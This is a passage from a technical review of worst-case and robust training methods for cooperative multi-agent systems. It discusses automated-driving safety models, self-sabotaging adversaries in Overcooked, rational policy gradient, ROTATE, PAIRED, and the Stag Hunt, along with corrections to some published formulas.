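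The middle row is a reasonable worst case, covering hard braking on a good road but not a crash ahead. The designer sets the limits by judging what is likely. Nguyen and colleagues similarly treat the disturbances permitted for a robot as part of its "operational design domain", the stated conditions in which a system must work. They compare this to a social contract between the operator and the public.

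IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, lists the kinds of assumptions about other road users that a safety model for automated driving has to consider in common situations, including how hard they may brake or accelerate. It leaves the numerical values to developers and regulators, so two cars that follow the standard can keep very different distances from other road users.

RSS also assigns responsibility, which helps with the problem of two cautious controllers. When one car follows another, the car behind is responsible for keeping the distance, so the two don't both try to correct the same gap. If all cars follow the rules and stay within the assumed limits, they cannot collide with each other in the RSS model. A driver who runs a red light is outside those limits, and the automated car must then avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

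The limit on braking is mostly physical, so the distance rule keeps its guarantee when other drivers adapt, but they can still slow the automated car down. In busy traffic, people tend to cut into a 40-metre gap. Each time someone does, the automated car has to fall back to restore its distance, and drivers who notice this may cut in more often.

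## Partners that share the goal, 2020 to 2026

Two robots carrying a table succeed or fail together, unlike two drivers with separate destinations. Neither robot has a reason to make the other fail, but either could do so by letting go. If the uncertainty set contains every physically possible partner, it includes one that lets go, and every policy fails with that partner. All policies then have the same worst-case value, so it can't be used to choose between them.

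Worst-case training assumes that other agents are hostile. That assumption is mostly accurate in zero-sum games, where a real opponent wants what the modelled adversary wants. The attackers that beat Go programs, for example, were playing to win. In a shared task, the assumption is wrong about the partner's aims. It also does more damage there, because a partner whose help is essential can make the task fail by refusing to help.

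### An adversary that ruins its own game

Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) study this failure in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* and call it self-sabotage. They define it as behaviour produced by a training objective that works against the agent's own interest in the underlying game. Their example is a one-move game in which both players receive the same payoff. The protagonist picks a row and the adversary picks a column. The payoffs below fit their description.

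| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

If the protagonist plays A with probability $x$, the payoff is $x$ against C, $1-x$ against D and $-1$ against E. An adversary trained to minimise the protagonist's payoff always picks E, even though E lowers its own payoff just as much. The protagonist then gets $-1$ whatever $x$ is, so its gradient is zero and it learns nothing.

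Weakening the adversary doesn't solve the problem. If it controls only a tenth of the partner's moves, it uses that tenth to play E. But without column E, the same adversary would be a useful training partner, because it would answer A with D and B with C until the protagonist mixed the two rows evenly, which guarantees an average of 0.5.

### Partners that must make sense to someone

Lauffer and colleagues' remedy is to allow only rational adversaries, meaning those that would be ideal partners for somebody. Let $\pi$ be the protagonist's policy, $\nu$ the adversary's, and $O$ the adversary's objective, such as the protagonist's return with the sign reversed. The adversary then solves

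$$\max_{\nu}\;O(\pi,\nu)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \nu\in\mathrm{BR}(\pi')\ \text{for some}\ \pi' .$$

Here $\mathrm{BR}(\pi')$ is the set of best responses to $\pi'$, meaning the policies that earn the adversary the most in the original game when the other player follows $\pi'$. Column E is never a best response, because either C or D always earns at least 0.5. Column D is a best response to a player who picks B. If the protagonist plays A, the adversary therefore picks D, and the protagonist can improve by playing B more often. The only equilibrium is the even mixture of A and B, which earns at least 0.5 on average with any rational partner. In a zero-sum game the constraint changes nothing, because the most harmful reply to the protagonist is also the adversary's best response to it.

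This constraint is hard to impose directly on a neural network, so Lauffer and colleagues' algorithm, rational policy gradient, divides the work between two agents. The adversary trains only to maximise its reward with a training partner, the manipulator. The manipulator has the hostile objective but can pursue it only by influencing what the adversary learns. In the matrix game, the manipulator plays B, the adversary learns to respond with D, and D then harms a protagonist that plays A.

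Each round of training works as follows:

1. Copy the adversary's parameters $\theta$.
2. Let the copy take one or more ordinary learning steps with the manipulator as its partner. Call the result $\theta'$.
3. Pair the updated copy with the protagonist and record the protagonist's return.
4. Adjust the manipulator's parameters $\phi$ in the direction that would have lowered that return.
5. Discard the copy, and let the real adversary take one learning step with the manipulator.

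The protagonist meanwhile learns to do as well as it can with the adversary. After training, the designer discards the manipulator.

Step 4 requires the manipulator to anticipate the adversary's learning. Let $U(\theta,\phi)$ be the adversary's return with the manipulator. With a single learning step of size $\alpha$ in step 2, $\theta'=\theta+\alpha\nabla_\theta U(\theta,\phi)$, so the manipulator's gradient is

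$$\frac{dO(\theta')}{d\phi}=\alpha\left(\frac{\partial^2U}{\partial\theta\,\partial\phi}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla O(\theta') .$$

The second derivative measures how a change in the manipulator alters what the adversary learns next. This technique, called opponent shaping, resembles the Stackelberg gradient that Huang and colleagues used, in which the protagonist anticipates the adversary's response.

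A manipulator could also do harm by training the adversary only in situations that never arise with the protagonist, so that the adversary performs poorly when the two meet. To prevent this, the adversary also trains to do well with the protagonist, and this objective has a weight of about 0.05 to 0.2. If the weight is too large, the manipulator loses its influence.

### Real and false incompatibility in a kitchen

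Many of the experiments use Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup in a small kitchen. Researchers often train the cooks by adversarial diversity, a search for policies that score well when paired with copies of themselves (self-play) but badly when paired with one another (cross-play). The policies are meant to do the task in different ways, so that a protagonist trained with all of them can cope with unfamiliar partners.

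In the Cramped Room layout, ordinary adversarial diversity scored 240 in self-play and 1.25 in cross-play. CoMeDi, a 2023 method designed to prevent sabotage, scored 220 and 2. Lauffer and colleagues' recordings show that the cooks, who had seemed to be using incompatible methods, were standing in front of the plate dispenser so that their partner couldn't finish a dish. With the rationality constraint, the cooks scored 240 in both self-play and cross-play. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that this layout contains very little genuine diversity.

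However, a low cross-play score doesn't prove sabotage. In the same kitchen, Lauffer and colleagues froze a cook that scored 240 in self-play and trained a rational adversary against it. The pair scored 4.6. The frozen cook relied on both of them moving clockwise around the kitchen, but the adversary moved anticlockwise, and each waited for the other to get out of the way. Training can repair this weakness, because a better cook would step aside.

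Rational policy gradient is slow to train. Adversarial diversity already took roughly twice as long to train because it doubles the number of agents, and adding manipulators made it another three times slower. The method also needs large batches of data because its second derivatives are hard to estimate from samples. Lauffer and colleagues have not proved that training ends with rational policies.

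The definition of rationality can also be too strict. In another of their matrix games, the protagonist chooses A or B and the partner chooses C, D or E. C gives both players 0.9 with A and nothing with B, D gives them 0.9 with B and nothing with A, and E always gives them 1. Only E is rational, so the protagonist never trains with C or D. If a real partner plays C out of habit, both players get 0.9 or nothing, depending on the protagonist's choice.

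When interests conflict, requiring the adversary to be rational may have no effect. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and each wants the other to swerve. Driving straight does the most harm, but it is also the best response to a driver who swerves. Rational and ordinary adversaries therefore both drive straight, and the protagonist learns to swerve against either.

### Regret instead of return

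Another way to avoid pointless sabotage is to give the adversary credit only for losses that the protagonist could have avoided. With a partner $\nu$, the protagonist's regret is

$$\max_{\pi'}R(\pi',\nu)-R(\pi,\nu),$$

the best return anyone could get with that partner minus the protagonist's own. In the first matrix game, column E causes no regret, because neither row earns more than −1. Against a protagonist who always plays A, column D causes a regret of 1. An adversary that maximises regret would therefore choose D without needing a rationality constraint.

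In 2020, Michael Dennis and coauthors introduced PAIRED, which uses this idea to generate training environments. It trains a third agent, the antagonist, to estimate the best achievable return. The adversary's reward is the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's, so the adversary gets no reward for creating an impossible environment.

Unlike a maze, a partner can behave differently with different players. It can cooperate with the antagonist and sabotage the protagonist, which produces high regret but teaches the protagonist nothing. Lauffer and colleagues tested this in a game where two players collect red and green coins and earn a reward for presenting coins of the same colour. Neither player can see where the other is. The table shows the reward at the end of training, then the frozen protagonist's reward against two kinds of new rational attacker.

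| Training method | End of training | Attacker maximises regret | Attacker minimises return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial training, rational | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| PAIRED | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| PAIRED, rational | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Adversarial diversity, rational | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.96 |

Ordinary adversarial training scored zero because of self-sabotage. PAIRED did little better until the researchers added the rationality constraint. The constraint alone didn't guarantee robustness, since adversarial diversity with the constraint was nearly as fragile as self-play.

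The last column alone is a poor test of robustness. The attacker that minimised return missed the weakness that the regret attacker found in the self-play policy. An attacker free to sabotage reduced every policy's reward to zero by collecting no coins, so it couldn't distinguish robust protagonists from fragile ones.

### Competence in every state

*ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) replaces strict rationality with competence, meaning that somebody must be able to achieve a good return with the partner. It first adds $\lambda V$ to the regret $V-U$ that the partner generator maximises, where $V$ is the best return anyone can get with a partner and $U$ is the protagonist's return. The generator then maximises $(1+\lambda)V-U$.

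A lower limit on competence follows in two steps. The most competent partner possible, with $V=V_{\max}$, gives the generator at least $\lambda V_{\max}$, because the protagonist's return can't exceed $V_{\max}$. The partner that the generator actually chooses must do at least as well, so

$$V\;\ge\;\frac{\lambda V_{\max}+U_{\min}}{1+\lambda},$$

where $U_{\min}$ is the protagonist's lowest return with any partner. If returns range from 0 to 10 and $\lambda=3$, somebody can earn at least 7.5 with the chosen partner.

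This bound covers only runs that start from the beginning of the task. Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot cook in a narrow corridor. The robot works well until its partner comes too close, then stops for the rest of the run. It counts as competent because a partner who keeps away can earn a high return. But once it stops, it blocks the kitchen and nobody can finish a dish. It can also pass Lauffer and colleagues' test, because it is an ideal partner for someone who never comes close.

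ROTATE therefore measures regret and competence from the states that occur in training, including those that only the protagonist reaches. To do this, it can let the protagonist work with the partner until a random moment, then replace the protagonist with a policy trained to be the partner's best response. If the replacement can't complete the task from there either, the partner has sabotaged it.

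Wang and colleagues checked this in a five-step game where either player could end the run, with a penalty for both. Partners trained to maximise regret only from the start of the run were almost certain to end it in more than a third of the 341 possible situations, while ROTATE's partners almost never did.

They then tested protagonists with 9 to 13 unfamiliar partners in each of six tasks, comprising five Overcooked kitchens and a game of gathering apples. ROTATE had the highest average score in five of the six. In the other, a kitchen where each cook has everything needed to work alone, training against partners that minimise the return scored highest. That method was the worst baseline in two tasks where the partners depended on each other, the apple game and a kitchen where the cooks have to pass each other ingredients.

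Making partners more cooperative didn't always help. In one kitchen, the protagonist learned most from partners trained with intermediate weights on competence. The theory guarantees that the partners are competent, but not that training with them produces a better protagonist. ROTATE also takes a lot of compute because it trains each new partner and its best response from scratch.

The competence test and the rationality test can disagree even in a game with a single move. Suppose the protagonist picks a row and its partner picks a column. Column C gives a shared reward of 1 with row A and 0 with row B, while column D gives 0.9 with A and −1 with B. Lauffer and colleagues count D as sabotage, because C is better for both players whichever row the protagonist picks. But when the protagonist plays A, D earns 90 percent of C's reward, so it passes any competence threshold up to 0.9, and the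 protagonist can learn to work with it.

In *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025) made partner generation more efficient by training partners in simulated runs. Simulated runs can start from any recorded state, so each partner also practises with a copy of itself from states reached in cross-play, where it has to remain useful. In one test, two agents had to meet at one of four landmarks, and either could end the run by leaving the area. The average sabotage rate across eight partners was 59 percent with plain diversity training, 9 percent with CoMeDi and 1 percent with the new method.

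That test used the exact dynamics, whereas the kitchen experiments used a learned model. In Cramped Room, the new partners served about 10 dishes per run in self-play and 0.4 in cross-play. Loo and colleagues count this gap as diversity, while Lauffer and colleagues found that similar gaps in the same kitchen came from sabotage. Only by examining the cooks' behaviour can we tell which it is. Forty people scored about as well with protagonists trained on the new partners as with protagonists trained on partners from the earlier methods.

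### The Stag Hunt

Worst-case training can fail even when every partner is rational and competent. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters each choose between hunting a stag, which takes both of them, and catching a hare alone. Suppose each hunter gets a reward of 4 if both hunt the stag, a hunter who hunts it alone gets 0, and catching a hare always gives 3. If the partner hunts the stag with probability $q$, hunting the stag gives an average reward of $4q$, so it is the better choice when $q$ exceeds 0.75.

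With a partner who cooperates 90 percent of the time, cooperating earns an average of 3.6. A designer who allows any probability of cooperation from 0.6 to 1 computes a worst case of 2.4 and makes the agent play safe, which earns 3. With this partner, playing safe gives up an average of 0.6 per meeting to raise the worst-case value from 2.4 to 3.

The loss grows if the partner adapts. Cooperating with an agent that always plays safe earns nothing, so the partner soon plays safe too. New data then seem to justify the designer's caution, as they did for the car at the narrow bridge. The other drivers at the bridge benefited by going first, but here both players are worse off, getting 3 instead of the 4 they could have had. Neither can fix this alone, because the first to cooperate again earns nothing until the other follows.

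The rationality constraint doesn't help, since playing safe is the best response to a partner who plays safe. Minimising worst-case regret makes the agent only slightly more willing to cooperate. If it cooperates with probability $x$, its regret is $3x$ with a partner who plays safe and $1-x$ with one who cooperates. Its worst-case regret is lowest at $x=\tfrac14$, so it still plays safe three times out of four.

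### Risk-averse returns and slower learning

Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Price of Paranoia* that making agents risk-averse about their returns widens this problem. Let the payoffs be $r_c$ for cooperating together, $r_h$ for playing safe and $r_s$ for cooperating alone, with $\Delta=r_c-r_s$. An agent that maximises its average return cooperates when the probability $q$ that its partner cooperates exceeds $p^\star=(r_h-r_s)/\Delta$. A risk-averse agent subtracts $\beta$ standard deviations from the average. This penalty lowers only the value of cooperating, because the return from playing safe has no variance.

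The payoff from cooperating has a standard deviation of $\Delta\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. The risk-averse agent is therefore indifferent when

$$r_s+q\Delta-\beta\Delta\sqrt{q(1-q)}=r_h .$$

Dividing by $\Delta$ gives the new threshold:

$$q=p^\star+\beta\sqrt{q(1-q)}\;\approx\;p^\star+\beta\sqrt{p^\star(1-p^\star)} .$$

The published formula divides the last term by $\Delta$ one extra time. This must be an error, because it makes the threshold depend on the payoffs' units. The argument still holds after the correction, and for any $\Delta$ above 1 the effect is larger than the published formula predicts. With payoffs of 4, 3 and 0 and $\beta=0.5$, the exact threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.9, whereas the published formula gives about 0.80.

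Ganguly and colleagues propose leaving the returns alone and damping the learning updates instead. When two agents learn together, each occasionally tries the safe action just to explore. The other may take this as a lasting change and stop cooperating. To prevent such overreactions, their algorithm keeps a running estimate $\hat p$ of how often the partner cooperates. It multiplies each update from a cooperative move by

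$$\tau=\frac{1}{1+\beta\hat p(1-\hat p)} .$$

Here $\beta$ sets the strength of the damping. With $\beta=1$, the update shrinks by 20 percent when the partner cooperates half the time and by about 8 percent when it cooperates 90 percent of the time. Updates from safe moves stay at full strength.

Ganguly and colleagues state that this lowers the threshold for cooperation by $\beta p^\star(1-p^\star)/\Delta$. Their own condition gives a different result. The algorithm compares every reward with an average of past rewards, $b$, so it learns to cooperate more when

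$$\tau\,(r_s+q\Delta-b)>r_h-b .$$

Solving this near $p^\star$ gives a threshold of

$$p^\star-\beta\,p^\star(1-p^\star)\,\frac{b-r_h}{\Delta} .$$

The published version leaves out the factor $b-r_h$, which determines the direction of the effect. In the example with $\beta=1$, the threshold is about 0.72 for an agent that has been earning 3.6 and about 0.78 for one that has been earning 2.4. Damping therefore helps to preserve cooperation that already works but makes failed cooperation harder to restart. The benefit is temporary because both actions earn $r_h$ at the original threshold, so once the average $b$ reflects the partner's current behaviour, it also equals $r_h$ and the shift disappears.

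In the main experiment, the damped agent settled on steady cooperation, while an undamped one cooperated about 63 percent of the time. The partner's probability of cooperating changed at random at every step, but the partner didn't learn, so the experiment didn't test whether two learning agents would unsettle each other. If the random draws favoured neither action, the partner cooperated half the time on average. With the paper's Stag Hunt payoffs (5, 2 and −5), cooperating would then earn an average of 0 and playing safe would earn 2, so steady cooperation would be a mistake.

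A second experiment supports the argument about risk-averse returns. When partners were very noisy, risk-averse agents ended up cooperating only about half the time, but agents that maximised only their average return kept cooperating more than 90 percent of the time. The second result fits poorly with the paper's claim that noise makes average-maximising agents stop cooperating for good.

### When some partners are faulty

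Defenders of worst-case training can reply that some real partners do fail at the shared task or work against it. A robot may have a jammed gripper, or an attacker may have taken control of it. Methods that train only with rational or competent partners leave out these cases. Wang and colleagues tested ROTATE only with partners designed to be competent, so its good scores don't show how well it works with a faulty one.

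A designer can allow for faulty partners without assuming that every partner is faulty. In the Stag Hunt, suppose a share $f$ of partners never cooperate and the rest cooperate 90 percent of the time. Cooperating with a randomly drawn partner earns an average of $3.6(1-f)$, which is more than 3 if $f$ is below one sixth. A designer who knows only that at most 15 percent of partners are faulty can therefore guarantee an average of at least 3.06 by cooperating. The worst case here is the highest possible share of faulty partners, which is capped much as a contamination set caps how often Nature may interfere.

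If the agent meets the same partner repeatedly, it can also learn which kind it has. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, a probability for each type of partner, and updates it after every meeting. Suppose that 10 percent of partners are faulty and that the agent learns about its partner only by trying to cooperate. After one failure, the chance that the partner is faulty rises from 10 to 53 percent:

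$$\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.9\times0.1}\approx0.53 .$$

The next attempt then has only a 43 percent chance of success, so the agent should play safe if only one meeting remains. But a success would prove that the partner works, and cooperating with a working partner earns 0.6 more per meeting than playing safe. A second attempt is therefore worthwhile if at least six more meetings will follow it. A plain worst-case agent would never make the first attempt.

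The prior is the weak point of this calculation, because the designer rarely knows how common faulty partners are. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) lets an adversary choose the prior over a fixed population of training partners. The adversary minimises the agent's return in one version and maximises the agent's regret in the other. The agent can remember what has happened and adapt to its partner during a run.

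They tested both versions in a three-round prisoner's dilemma with nine training partners, including one that always defected, and in two cooking tasks with partners not seen in training. In the dilemma, each player earns 4 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns 0.

| How training chooses partners | Dilemma: lowest return | Dilemma: largest regret | Dilemma: average return | Cooking: lowest return | Cooking: average return |
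|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior that minimises return | 3.00 | 9.00 | 7.69 | 66 | 196 |
| Prior that maximises regret | 2.26 | 3.79 | 8.23 | 65 | 172 |
| All partners equally likely | 2.00 | 4.97 | 8.54 | 34 | 151 |
| Self-play | 0.47 | 10.19 | 7.25 | 7 | 117 |

In the dilemma, the prior that minimised return made the agent train almost entirely with the defector. The agent learned to defect and had no sensible response to a partner who cooperated. Two copies of an agent that always defects earn 3 each when they could have earned 12, which gives the regret of 9 in the table. Villin and colleagues point out that another policy could probably match the agent's worst-case return and do better with every other partner. The max-min objective scores only the worst case, so it does not favour such a policy.

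In the kitchens, the same method did best on average and tied for the highest minimum return. There, Villin and colleagues assume that no partner can make the agent's choices irrelevant, so the agent can learn something even from the worst partner. Their estimates of regret were rough, which may have hurt the other version's performance. Worst-case training worked well with a population of imperfect but useful partners, but badly when one partner was hostile and the agent stopped meeting the others.

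The guarantees cover the training partners and, more weakly, partners close to them. If a new partner's action probabilities differ from those of some training partner by less than $\varepsilon$ in total, the agent's return changes by less than $\varepsilon T^2r/2$, where $T$ is the number of rounds and $r$ the largest payoff. Villin and colleagues tested the dilemma with $\varepsilon=0.5$, for which the bound is 11.25. This bound is uninformative even over three rounds, because subtracting it from the worst-case return of 3 gives a negative number and no payoff in the game is below zero.

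A compromised partner can differ from the training population much more than that. It might cooperate perfectly for months and then let go when the load is heaviest. By then, a Bayesian agent whose prior includes only working partners and permanently faulty ones would be almost certain that this partner was safe.
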